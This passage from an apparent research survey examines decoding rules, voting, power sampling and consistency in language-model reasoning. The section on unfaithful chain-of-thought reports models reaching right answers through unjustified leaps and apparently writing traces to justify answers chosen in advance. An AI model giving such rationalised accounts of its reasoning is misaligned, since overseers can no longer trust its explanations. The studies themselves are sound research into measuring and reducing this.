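A decoding rule can help only if the model gives some probability to consistent reasoning. There is evidence that models internally represent the distinction this reasoning requires, between what a character believes and what is true. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two 7-billion-parameter models as the models processed false-belief stories. The classifiers could identify the character's belief and the true state of the world separately. This supports Hu and Zhu's view that a model may answer wrongly because it fails to use what it has represented, but it doesn't show that the model would use the information in a trace.

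There is also evidence that part of the inconsistency is in the model's probabilities. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, gave GPT-4o two sets of stories with the same logical structure. In one, a character chooses between a nearby box of fruit and a basket about 50 steps away. In the other, a character chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90. Each combination of beliefs and preferences about fruit has an exact counterpart in the film stories.

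The researchers recorded the probabilities GPT-4o gave to the possible answers, so random sampling didn't affect the results. If GPT-4o applied the same reasoning to both settings, its probabilities in one should closely predict those in the other. The correlation was 0.78 for inferred beliefs, but only 0.48 for the character's next action and 0.18 for inferred desires, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Within each set of stories, GPT-4o's predictions matched a model of human judgement better than any of the simpler alternatives. Its answers could therefore look sensible in each setting without following the same principles in both.

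A better decoder might not remove this inconsistency, because it is in the probabilities themselves. A written trace might help, since Muchovej and colleagues asked for answers without one. They used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the correlations may not hold for current models.

### Giving the model a checked record of events

If a model loses track of the valve, a program can track it instead. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, had GPT-4o translate each story into a starting situation and a list of actions, such as Mary moving to the kitchen. A program then carried out the actions one at a time and recorded the situation after each. It skipped any action that was impossible at that point, such as taking an object from another room. GPT-4o then used the record to answer the question.

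They tested the method on three benchmarks harder than BigToM. MMToM-QA involves one person moving around a house, MuMa-ToM involves several people who act and talk, and FanToM involves conversations that some participants partly miss. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What GPT-4o received | MMToM-QA | MuMa-ToM | FanToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The story, with a request for step-by-step reasoning | 61.4 | 41.8 | 45.3 |
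| A structured list of events, not checked | 77.4 | 79.6 | 74.7 |
| A checked record of every situation | 88.3 | 88.8 | 80.0 |
| Human participants | 82.5 | 93.5 | 87.5 |

The gains are large, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved in much the same way. Yi and colleagues conclude that models lose points on these benchmarks mostly because they misread events and lose track of them, not because they fail to reason about beliefs. These failures are harder to separate than that suggests, because the program also takes over some of the reasoning about beliefs. It records which objects each character has seen and which remarks each has heard, and working out what characters have seen is a large part of working out what they believe.

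Some errors remained even with a correct record. Yi and colleagues examined 40 wrong answers from MMToM-QA and MuMa-ToM, and attributed 27 to faulty reasoning and 13 to errors in the record. In one story, Karen opens a microwave, sees some chips and leaves them there. The model inferred that Karen was looking for chips, although leaving them suggests she was not. The annealed trace about Carlos avoided this kind of mistake because it included what he would do under each belief.

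### Larger models on belief and plot

Larger models do better on these stories but still make similar errors on the harder versions. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) cites a comparison of 41 open-weight models in which larger models were more sensitive to what a character knows. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which also covers 41 open-weight models, finds that people are still more sensitive to what a character knows than the models are.

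In *MuSeToM*, Chan, Chung and colleagues (2026) turned BigToM and other stories into 2,415 questions about when a character should change their mind. For example, Noor believes that a cappuccino contains oat milk. She has good reason to change her mind if she tastes almond in the foam, but not if she only notices a carton of almond milk nearby. Models often treated noticing the carton as enough reason for her to change her mind.

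The best of 18 models at judging whether the belief should change, MiniMax-M2.5, was correct 86.1% of the time. Kimi-K2-Thinking scored highest, at 75.4%, on what the character would now believe. Three graduate students, a very small sample, averaged about 94% on both questions. A distracting detail reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's accuracy on the first question from 82.6% to 56.0%, but some weaker models scored higher with it. The tendency to change beliefs too readily resembles Qwen3-1.7B's mistake in Hu and Zhu's experiment, which was to change the character's belief just because the world had changed.

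The form of the question can also affect the reasoning. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 and a reasoning version of Qwen3-8B did much better on HiToM, a benchmark of nested beliefs, when they were not given a list of options. With the list, the models tended to look for the option that fitted best instead of working out the answer from the story. Every question in Hu and Zhu's experiment had two options, so their results may not apply to open questions.

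Gong and colleagues also report that longer reasoning made answers worse. On HiToM, OpenAI's o3 fell from 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort to 69.3% at its highest. Qwen3-8B scored 55.8% without extended reasoning and 48.1% with it, but 70.6% when the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer.

Part of this effect may come from the experiment's limit of 2,048 tokens per response. DeepSeek-R1's errors were concentrated in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, roughly where such a limit would cut off English text. Some of the responses marked wrong may have been unfinished, in which case stopping the reasoning early would help by leaving room for an answer. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that reasoning models are more robust to changes in the wording of belief tests.

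Most belief tests also ask about a single moment. Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, argue that such tests don't measure whether a model can follow a belief as it changes and later recall what a character used to think. Following a longer plot requires both abilities, for facts as well as beliefs. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (2025) tests whether models can detect continuity errors, where a story contradicts something it has already established. For example, a story would contain such an error if it said the rain opened a valve that was already open. Finding these errors requires comparing sentences and knowing how valves, floods and people normally behave. The *Lost in Stories* benchmark by Li and colleagues covers stories that models write themselves. It has 2,000 prompts and sorts contradictions into 19 types, so researchers could use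 it to measure which types a change of decoding rule removes.

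## Does getting the same answer again show that the reasoning holds together?

If a model reaches the same answer in many separate reasoning traces, that answer is more likely to be right, and choosing it raises scores on problems with one short answer. But traces that agree on the answer may all be unsound, and the model may still contradict that answer when asked a related question.

### Voting on the answer

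Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed replacing greedy decoding, then the usual way to produce a trace, with voting. A program samples several traces for one question and returns the most common final answer. Despite the name, self-consistency voting never checks whether a trace is consistent with itself or with the problem. It relies on different correct arguments all reaching the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to answers that differ from one another.

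The vote estimates a sum that no program could compute directly, the total probability of an answer over all the traces that could lead to it:

total(a) = the sum of p(z, a) over every trace z

If an answer has a total probability of 0.60, about 24 of 40 sampled traces will end in it. The table shows the effect of voting over 40 traces for PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022. AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra problems, and CommonsenseQA contains everyday questions.

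| Test | Greedy decoding | Vote of 40 traces |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| SVAMP | 79.0% | 86.6% |
| AQuA | 35.8% | 48.3% |
| StrategyQA | 75.3% | 81.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 79.0% | 80.7% |

These gains required generating about 40 times as many tokens. Voting also helped less with a weak model, UL2 (20 billion parameters), whose score on GSM8K rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%.

A vote can give a different answer from a search for the most probable text. In the A/B example, suppose the three B texts (0.20 each) are different arguments for one answer, and A-x (0.40) gives another. A large vote then picks the B answer, because its texts total 0.60. Greedy decoding also picks B, while the power distribution favours A. The table shows how often a vote picks the B answer, depending on where its traces come from.

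| Traces in the vote | Ordinary sampling | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 43% |
| 5 | 68% | 37% |
| 41 | 90% | 18% |
| 101 | 98% | 7% |

Voting over more samples makes the leading answer win more often, whether or not it is right. Suppose a model reaches answer A by one route and answer B by several. B is the better choice if the right answer can be reached by several routes, as in many mathematics problems. A is better if the problem has one standard solution and a tempting mistake that people make in several ways. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so they can't show which answer is right.

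There was already a sign of this conflict in the 2022 experiments. Wang, Wei and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability of the whole trace, and PaLM's score on GSM8K fell from 74.4% to 59.9%. Sampling a trace with probability p and then weighting it by p counts it in proportion to p², so the weighted vote roughly estimates each answer's total under the power distribution at α = 2. When they used the average probability per token instead, the weights were nearly equal and the score was 74.1%.

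### Sharpening traces before the vote

Power sampling often improves a single response in mathematics, but using it to sharpen traces before voting on them can lower the score. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma found that this happened in seven of nine settings, with drops of up to 18.5 points.

They drew eight ordinary traces for each question from three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, and used the same eight in every vote. In the plain vote, each trace counts once. In the sharpened vote, each trace is weighted by the cube of its probability, p³, so the ordinary samples give an estimate for the power distribution at α = 4. A trace twice as probable as another then counts eight times as much. The questions came from LiveAoPSBench (olympiad-level mathematics), PHYSICS (university problems) and BigCodeBench (programming tasks). Two programs rarely match word for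 word, so for BigCodeBench the researchers replaced the count with a method that finds the dominant group of similar programs.

| Test | Model | One trace | Plain vote | Sharpened vote | Rank-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveAoPSBench | Nemotron 4B | 21.5 | 34.1 | 15.7 | 33.1 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 59.2 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 64.7 |
| | Ministral 8B | 44.2 | 50.2 | 46.4 | 51.6 |
| PHYSICS | Nemotron 4B | 18.9 | 23.9 | 16.9 | 23.6 |
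| | Qwen3.5-9B | 69.4 | 72.9 | 71.0 | 72.8 |
| | Ministral 8B | 36.0 | 43.2 | 39.3 | 43.7 |
| BigCodeBench | Nemotron 4B | 17.5 | 24.4 | 22.5 | 24.6 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 36.6 | 38.3 | 37.7 |
| | Ministral 8B | 29.1 | 33.4 | 34.8 | 34.9 |

On mathematics and physics, the sharpened vote with Nemotron did worse than a single trace. Sharpening can lower the score even when it makes a correct trace more likely. In the setting that Yang, Sun and Ma analyse most closely, the average share of probability on correct traces rose from 0.433 to 0.464, but the right answer went from leading the strongest wrong answer by an average of 0.132 to trailing it by an average of 0.072.

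Both changes can happen together, as in this small example. Three traces lead to the right answer, each with probability 0.15. One wrong answer has a single trace with probability 0.27, and 28 other wrong answers have probability 0.01 each. The power distribution at α = 2 squares these probabilities and rescales them.

| Answer | Ordinary sampling | Power distribution, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, three traces | 45.0% | 47.1% |
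| Strongest wrong answer, one trace | 27.0% | 50.9% |
| All other wrong answers | 28.0% | 2.0% |

Squaring moves probability away from the 28 rare mistakes, mostly to the single most probable trace. This slightly raises the chance that one sampled trace gives the right answer, to 47.1%. But a user who takes a large enough vote will almost always get the wrong answer, although a vote without squaring would have been right. The chance that at least one of several traces is correct also rises slightly, so pass@k doesn't show that voting has become worse.

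The same power also affects some questions far more than others. If two traces differ by 1 in log-probability, a weight of p³ makes the more likely one count about 20 times as much as the other. If they differ by 10, which is a small gap for texts of thousands of tokens, it counts about 10 trillion times as much. With such weights, the most probable of the eight traces probably often decided the sharpened vote by itself. Shorter texts tend to have higher sequence probability, which may be why Nemotron's scores fell so far.

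A vote among fresh samples from the power distribution could therefore turn out differently. In a separate check, the researchers compared a vote across eight runs of Power-SMC with a weighted vote among the eight candidates of one run. The two methods agreed on 99.55% of 1,118 questions. But this is weak evidence about reweighting ordinary traces on hard problems, because the candidates came from Power-SMC and the model answered 91% of the questions correctly.

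The last column of the table above shows the paper's fix, which weights each trace by its probability rank among the eight instead of by the probability itself. The weight rises with rank but levels off near the top, so the most probable trace counts only about one and a half times as much as the least probable. This vote beat the plain vote in five settings, tied in one and never scored more than a point below it. Its largest gain over the plain vote was 1.5 points, so most of its advantage over the sharpened vote comes from staying close to a plain count.

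### Sharpening the totals

Voting requires an automatic way to tell whether two answers match. That is easy for numbers, but two correct programs may have different variable names, loops and helper functions, so a vote would count them as different answers.

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, apply the power to each answer's total instead of to each complete text. The weights of an answer a under the two methods are:

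power distribution: the sum of p(z, a)^α over every trace z

answer-level sharpening: (the sum of p(z, a) over every trace z)^α

In the A/B example at α = 2, answer-level sharpening gives the B answer a weight of 0.60² = 0.36 and the A answer 0.40² = 0.16. The B answer's chance is therefore 69%, compared with 43% under the power distribution. At α = 4, its chance is 84%, compared with 16% under the power distribution. As α grows, answer-level sharpening approaches always choosing the answer with the highest total probability, as does a vote when the number of traces grows.

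A temperature of 0.5 gave the first tokens, B and A, these same weights of 0.36 and 0.16. Low-temperature sampling sharpens the answer totals in this example because the first token determines the answer. In a real trace, an early token rarely determines the answer, so the two methods differ.

Nobody can compute the totals for a real model, but there is a way round this when the power is a whole number K. Raising a total to the power K gives the chance that K independent traces would all lead to that answer. The decoder uses this fact as follows:

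1. Sample K reasoning traces, stopping each one where the answer would begin.
2. For the next token of the answer, have the model compute its probabilities after each of the K traces.
3. Multiply the K probabilities of each candidate token, rescale the products to add up to 1, and draw a token.
4. Add this token to a single answer shared by all the traces, and repeat until the answer ends.

Suppose there are two traces (K = 2) and the next token is either *8* or *9*. The model gives *8* a probability of 0.9 after one trace and 0.6 after the other. The decoder multiplies the probabilities for each token, which gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for *8* and 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 for *9*, so it writes *8* with probability 0.54/0.58, or 93%. The decoder can also write programs this way, because it combines the traces' support for each next token and doesn't need to compare finished programs.

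Step 3 rescales at every token, so it leaves out a lookahead factor for the rest of the answer. Arzhantsev and colleagues tested a corrected version on a set of programming problems. Both versions produced a usable program for 62 of the problems. The two programs were identical for 41 of these, and the rest differed only in names, comments or ways of writing the same logic.

The next table shows the percentage of correct answers for two Qwen3 models with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Answer-level sharpening and the vote each used 32 traces. Power sampling has no scores for the larger model because it took more than four hours per prompt.

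| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary sampling | 70.9 | 84.3 | 26.6 |
| | Power sampling, α = 4 | 69.4 | 89.0 | 30.3 |
| | Vote | 84.8 | 88.4 | 27.4 |
| | Answer-level sharpening | 84.0 | 92.7 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary sampling | 84.5 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| | Vote | 93.2 | 85.4 | 30.9 |
| | Answer-level sharpening | 92.4 | 87.8 | 34.3 |

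Plain voting scored slightly higher than answer-level sharpening on mathematics, where a program can easily tell whether two answers match, but lower on both programming tests. On HumanEval+ with the smaller model, answer-level sharpening took about three minutes per problem, compared with 115 for power sampling. The paper's full results give power sampling 64.8% on MATH500 instead of 69.4%, but both scores are below that of ordinary sampling.

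Part of the gain over a single trace probably comes from the token limit. With ordinary sampling, Qwen3-4B scored 29.2% on MATH500 with a limit of 2,048 tokens and 70.9% with 8,192, so many traces under the lower limit must have hit it before finishing. A single unfinished trace gives no answer, but a group of 32 can still give one if some of its traces finish.

In *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) use separate powers for the traces and the answer totals, so we can see what each contributes. They tested Qwen3-8B on 60 AIME problems, with 16 traces and 32 candidate answers for each problem. The table gives the average chance of choosing a right answer, then the share of problems with a right answer among the 32 candidates.

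| Power on traces | Power on answer totals | Right answer chosen | Right answer among the 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66.5% | 82.8% |
| 1 | 4 | 76.9% | 82.8% |
| 1.005 | 1 | 71.8% | 78.3% |
| 1.005 | 4 | 74.6% | 78.3% |

Sharpening only the answer totals gained 10.4 points. Sharpening only the traces gained 5.3 points, but it removed the last right answer from some problems. If two traces differ by 400 in log-probability, even a power of 1.005 multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by e², or about 7. Using both powers scored 2.3 points less than sharpening the totals alone, but that difference is little more than one problem, so it doesn't establish that sharpening the traces does harm.

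The gain looks larger in the paper's comparison with ordinary sampling. Qwen3-8B scored 55.6% on these problems with ordinary sampling and 77.2% with the best version of the new method. However, only the new method stopped a trace that had reached its limit and made the model give an answer. With both powers set to 1, this rule alone accounts for roughly half the difference.

### Agreement on a bad argument

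None of these methods checks whether a trace supports its answer. If the reasoning in a trace establishes *Moonstruck* but its final answer is *Please Give*, the program counts a vote for *Please Give*. Voting therefore can't repair a failure of closure, the link between a trace and its answer, and can only outnumber such failures if other traces end with a different answer.

Traces from one model also don't independently confirm an answer, because they are all sampled from the same probabilities. If the model makes the same error 60% of the time, a majority vote over many traces will almost always return that error. Sampling more traces reduces the effect of chance on the result but doesn't change the model's probabilities.

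A model can reach the right answer through bad arguments. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for unjustified leaps in solutions that reached the right answer, using 215 problems from the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found that n = 1 works. For n = 2 it tried only a = 1 and b = 2, which gives 14 on the left and would require c² = 3.5. It then claimed that a "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but one failed trial can't rule out solutions for n = 2, let alone for every larger n.

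To see whether such leaps were accidents, the researchers had the models solve the same problems again. The new solutions contained an unjustified leap 65% of the time, compared with 18.8% across all the problems. A vote on these problems could be unanimous and correct even though most of the traces don't justify the answer.

When asked separately, the strongest models classed their own leaps in reasoning as illogical. Checking the argument can therefore reveal a fault that counting matching answers would miss, even if the same model does the checking.

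### Repetition at temperature 0

Even greedy decoding can vary from run to run, because rounding makes a token's score depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

Thinking Machines argues that the order of addition changes because the number of requests processed together changes. A server handles several users' requests in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is, and the programs that do the arithmetic split up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. A common explanation is that a chip does many calculations at once and adds the results in whatever order they finish. Thinking Machines rejects this for language models because a chip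 that processes exactly the same set of requests twice produces exactly the same numbers.

The laboratory tested this on a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. According to lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, it sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and received 80 different responses of 1,000 tokens each. It then rewrote the arithmetic so that the order of addition no longer depended on the batch. After that, all 1,000 responses were identical, though the model ran more slowly.

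The variation matters more in long reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) finds that a small rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought, especially in reasoning-trained models, and change the measured accuracy. The same model can therefore get different scores under greedy decoding when the number or type of chips changes.

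The repaired system makes experiments reproducible, but its 1,000 identical responses are no more evidence that the reasoning holds together than one response is. When 1,000 traces from ordinary sampling agree on an answer, they at least show that the model gives that answer a high total probability. Perfectly repeatable greedy decoding would return the same trace 1,000 times, including any false step in it, even if the answer's total probability were low.

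### Contradictions between separate questions

Repeating a question can't show whether its answer fits the model's answers to other questions. Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether answers fit together by using pairs of questions that reverse a comparison, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. The model gets each question separately, so it can't see its other answer. For any pair in the test, answering Yes to both or No to both is a contradiction.

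One pair of questions concerns the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and answered No. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it reasoned that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and again answered No. Each trace seems plausible by itself, but the first argument implies the second answer should be Yes.

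Gemini answered No in 198 of 200 samples for the first question and 126 of 200 for the second. At those rates, a single pair of answers is contradictory about 63% of the time. Voting over 41 traces on each question raises the chance of a contradiction to about 96%, because it makes each answer more stable.

The full test has 4,834 pairs on subjects such as the release dates of films, the lengths of books and the locations of places. Fifteen models and one base model answered each question ten times, at a temperature of 0.7. The researchers counted a pair as contradictory if it met three conditions:

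- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards Yes or towards No on that type of comparison in general.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose right answer went against this leaning.

The table gives the rates for ten of the models.

| Model | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
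| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base model | 3.25% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instruction-tuned | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, second version | 0.45% |
| DeepSeek R1, reasoning-trained | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning-trained | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 0.04% |

The rates are far lower for reasoning-trained models, although the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to them without such training. Some of the low rates are partly due to refusals. With a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused to give a definite answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions. With 64,000 tokens, that fell to 6.5%, but the model contradicted itself slightly more often because it invented reasons for an answer instead of refusing.

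Temperature made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini's rate, which was 13.1% at a temperature of 0.3, 13.7% at 0.7 and 12.7% at 1.0. This is good evidence that the contradictions come from the model's probabilities and not from chance in sampling, although the tests didn't include greedy decoding.

A typical model changed its facts in about half of its contradictory pairs, for example by giving a film one release date for one question and another date for the reverse. In a further 18%, it kept the same facts but changed the argument, as Gemini did with the river. The researchers think that models often lean towards an answer before they start to reason, then write a trace to justify it. They could partly detect this leaning in the models' internal activity before the trace began. They acknowledge that the facts may instead change because different wording leads the model to recall different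 information.

Ambiguous questions could also produce apparent contradictions. The researchers filtered them out over several rounds but estimate that about 2% of the remaining pairs are ambiguous. That is more than the best models' total contradiction rate, so some of their few contradictions may be defensible answers to ambiguous questions. The result for weaker models is more secure, and it also held up in a separate test on 2,650 pairs of places, in which the places in each north–south comparison had nearly the same longitude.

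### Probabilities that don't add up

When a model gives probabilities instead of Yes or No, we can measure how badly its answers conflict. In an example from *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), four models each estimate the chance that the largest stock market launch by a US AI start-up in 2026 will come from a particular part of the industry. Each model is shown only its own part. The four parts cover every possibility and don't overlap, so the probabilities should add up to 1. The estimates are 0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71. Each could be reasonable by itself, but they add up to 2.50.

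Kotawala measures the conflict as the distance from the estimates to the nearest set that obeys the rules of probability. For a partition, a set of outcomes of which exactly one must happen, the distance is usually

|the sum of the estimates − 1| ÷ √(the number of outcomes)

which gives 1.50/2 = 0.75 here. For a negation, the two questions are whether something will happen and whether it won't, so the formula is the same with two outcomes. The paper also tests questions about "A and B" and "A or B", where, for instance, "A and B" can't be more likely than A.

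The paper compares four runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperatures of 0.7 and 0 to test whether random sampling causes the conflict. The table gives the average distance when a program takes each estimate from a randomly chosen run.

| Relation between the questions | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.025 | 0.096 |
| A and B | 0.019 | 0.023 |
| A or B | 0.040 | 0.074 |
| Partition | 0.058 | 0.025 |

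At temperature 0, the distance nearly quadrupled for negations and fell by 56% for partitions, so removing the random draw did not reliably make the combined answers more consistent. This result doesn't measure how consistent a single greedy run is, because the program adjusts each run's estimates to obey the rules of probability before mixing the runs. If the four runs had been identical, the mixture would have been consistent and the distance would have been zero.

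The figures at temperature 0 must therefore come from differences between runs that should have been identical, such as those caused by changing batch sizes. Kotawala reads them as evidence that the model answers inconsistently when it sees each question alone, but the design can't separate that inconsistency from variation between runs. The set of questions was also smaller at temperature 0 (60 groups for each of the first three relations and 30 partitions, compared with 80 and 40), so the direction of the changes is more informative than their exact size.

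Another of the paper's experiments tested repetition more directly by raising the number of samples behind each estimate from 8 to 32, using a mix of estimates from three different models. The average distance stayed at 0.143 for negations and rose from 0.076 to 0.082 for partitions. Averaging more answers to each question made the estimates steadier, but they conflicted just as much. Estimates from a group of newer models that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 conflicted less, with an average distance of 0.072 on partitions compared with 0.118 for the smaller models, but 97.8% of the group's combined estimates still broke the rules.

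Showing the models how the questions were connected did help. On 20 partitions, the average distance fell from 0.519 to 0.298 when the models were shown all the outcomes, the rule that the estimates must add up to 1, and each other's first estimates. A program can also remove the conflict completely by moving the estimates to the nearest consistent set. In the stock market example, it subtracts 0.375 from each estimate, leaving 0.015, 0.355, 0.295 and 0.335. This adjustment made forecasts more accurate on average for three of the four relations, but someone has to tell the program how the questions are related.

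*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model finds the connections itself. The paper defines coherence as the joint probability of a model's answers to many different questions. To increase it, a program takes one question at a time and has the model answer it again with all its other current answers in the context. Gemini's answer about the Ajay River, once in the context, would support answering Yes about the salt flat.

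The method samples repeatedly, as voting does, but it measures how well each answer fits the others instead of how often the model gives it. Qiu and colleagues prove that, within a certain class of methods, preferring coherent sets of answers gives the best guarantee of accuracy when the model's own probabilities are a good guide to the truth. If the model assigns higher probability to a mistaken view of the subject, every answer in the most coherent set may repeat the mistake.

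## How much does decoding still matter for models trained to reason?

The decoding rule usually affects a reasoning-trained model's accuracy less than a base model's, because training has already provided some of the gain that a better decoder would bring. *Sharpen Without Search* reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 raised the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, from 50% to 70%. The same change left DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, which had been trained with reinforcement learning, at 47%. The two models differ in more than their training, so the comparison is only suggestive. Wu and colleagues similarly found that Qwen3's single-trace accuracy was almost the same at every temperature they tried. The main exception is greedy decoding, which can make a reasoning-trained model repeat itself in a loop.

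### One reward for a whole response

Reinforcement learning scores a response only after the model has finished it. Raschka (2026) explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that the reward for DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model, depended on the final answer and the format, not on the reasoning trace. DeepSeek had tried to use the trace in training and found that it didn't help.

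The reward changes every token's probability. Training makes correct responses more likely, so an opening that often leads to right answers gains probability, even if the model rarely chose it before. The trained model still writes one token at a time, but its next-token probabilities now reflect which tokens tend to lead to right answers.

An idealised version of the training makes this exact. Let the reward r be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let a penalty of strength β keep the new model close to the original. Talwar and colleagues give the best possible result as

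new p(text) = p(text) × e^(r/β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Before rescaling, every correct text gains the same factor, M = e^(1/β). Adding up the futures of a single token v gives

new p(v) is proportional to p(v) × (1 − s(v) + M × s(v))

where s(v) is the chance that the original model reaches a right answer after v. The term in brackets looks ahead, as the power distribution's lookahead factor does, but it depends on whether the futures are correct and not on how concentrated they are.

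In the earlier toy example, the model starts with PLAN 40% of the time, and its calculation is then right 95% of the time. A guess is right 55% of the time. For M = 10, the table compares this case with one where the calculation is wrong 95% of the time.

| Chance of starting with PLAN | Original model | Power distribution, α = 4 | Trained on rewards, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation usually right | 40% | 54.8% | 51.7% |
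| Calculation usually wrong | 40% | 54.8% | 14.0% |

Rewards can train the model away from a confident but faulty calculation, which sharpening can't do. But a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound calculation, so the trained model in the first row still guesses 46% of the time, however large M becomes. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) states the general point in its title. Real training uses a limited number of samples, often without the penalty, so its results can differ noticeably from this formula.

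### Searching inside a trace

A trace in which the model makes a mistake and then corrects it earns the same reward as one that goes straight to the answer. Models can therefore learn to check their work and try alternatives without examples of either.

Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, gave an early description of such traces. They had GPT-4o divide 400 of DeepSeek-R1's traces into stages and checked its labels themselves. A typical trace restates the problem, works through to a first answer, reconsiders that answer at least once, and settles on a final one.

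In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 had to count the ways eight people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. It treated the three as a block. The block and the other five people can sit around the table in 120 ways, and the three friends can sit in 6 orders within the block, which gives 720, the right answer. The model then tried fixing Pierre's seat and putting the other two on either side of him, which gives 240 because it leaves out every arrangement with Pierre at one end of the group. It went back and forth between 720 and 240, and in its twentieth round of reconsideration it arrived at 480.

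The long rounds usually try a new approach. Many of the short ones repeat a check the model has already made, which Marjanović and colleagues call rumination. Traces for harder mathematics problems contain more repetition. The same paper compares the rounds to self-consistency voting done in sequence. The similarity is limited because each new attempt has all the earlier ones in its context, so the attempts aren't independent, and no step tallies their answers.

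An outside search can also delete a failed attempt, which an ordinary trace would keep. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) trains a model to write a backtrack command. When the model writes one, a program cuts the context back to an earlier step and inserts a short note on what went wrong.

It is unclear how much of DeepSeek-R1's style came from rewards alone. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a preliminary version, learned through reinforcement learning, without worked examples, to reconsider its work. But DeepSeek also trained the final model on filtered traces, some of which people had corrected, and Marjanović and colleagues warn that this may have shaped the patterns they found.

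Later models organise the same activities differently. A follow-up by Marjanović and colleagues found that Qwen3 reasons much as DeepSeek-R1 does, while gpt-oss reasons very differently. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) compares frontier models on mathematics and finds that they all use a similar mix of analysis, exploration and checking but arrange these activities differently. OpenAI's Astra has the most compact structure. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) rebuilds traces as trees that a program can verify, to see how their shape changes as puzzles become more complex.

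*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) finds that starting a trace with "Okay" or "Alright" instead of "Let" or "To" triggers backtracking in some models, with longer responses and better results in mathematics. But backtracking made answers to factual questions worse.

### How few tokens the training needs to change

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* measures how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from particular tokens. On 120 AIME problems, it compares Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning. A hybrid decoder runs both models at every step. If their most probable tokens differ, it uses the trained model's token, and otherwise it samples from the base model. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens.

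| What wrote the response | Correct answers, one attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, made to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Hybrid decoder | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |
| Base model, made to write "Wait" at fixed cues | 4.5% |

The hybrid recovered about nine-tenths of the gain. A few borrowed tokens can redirect everything the base model writes next. Here, the average response grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217. Avoiding random draws at these points accounts for little of the gain (third row).

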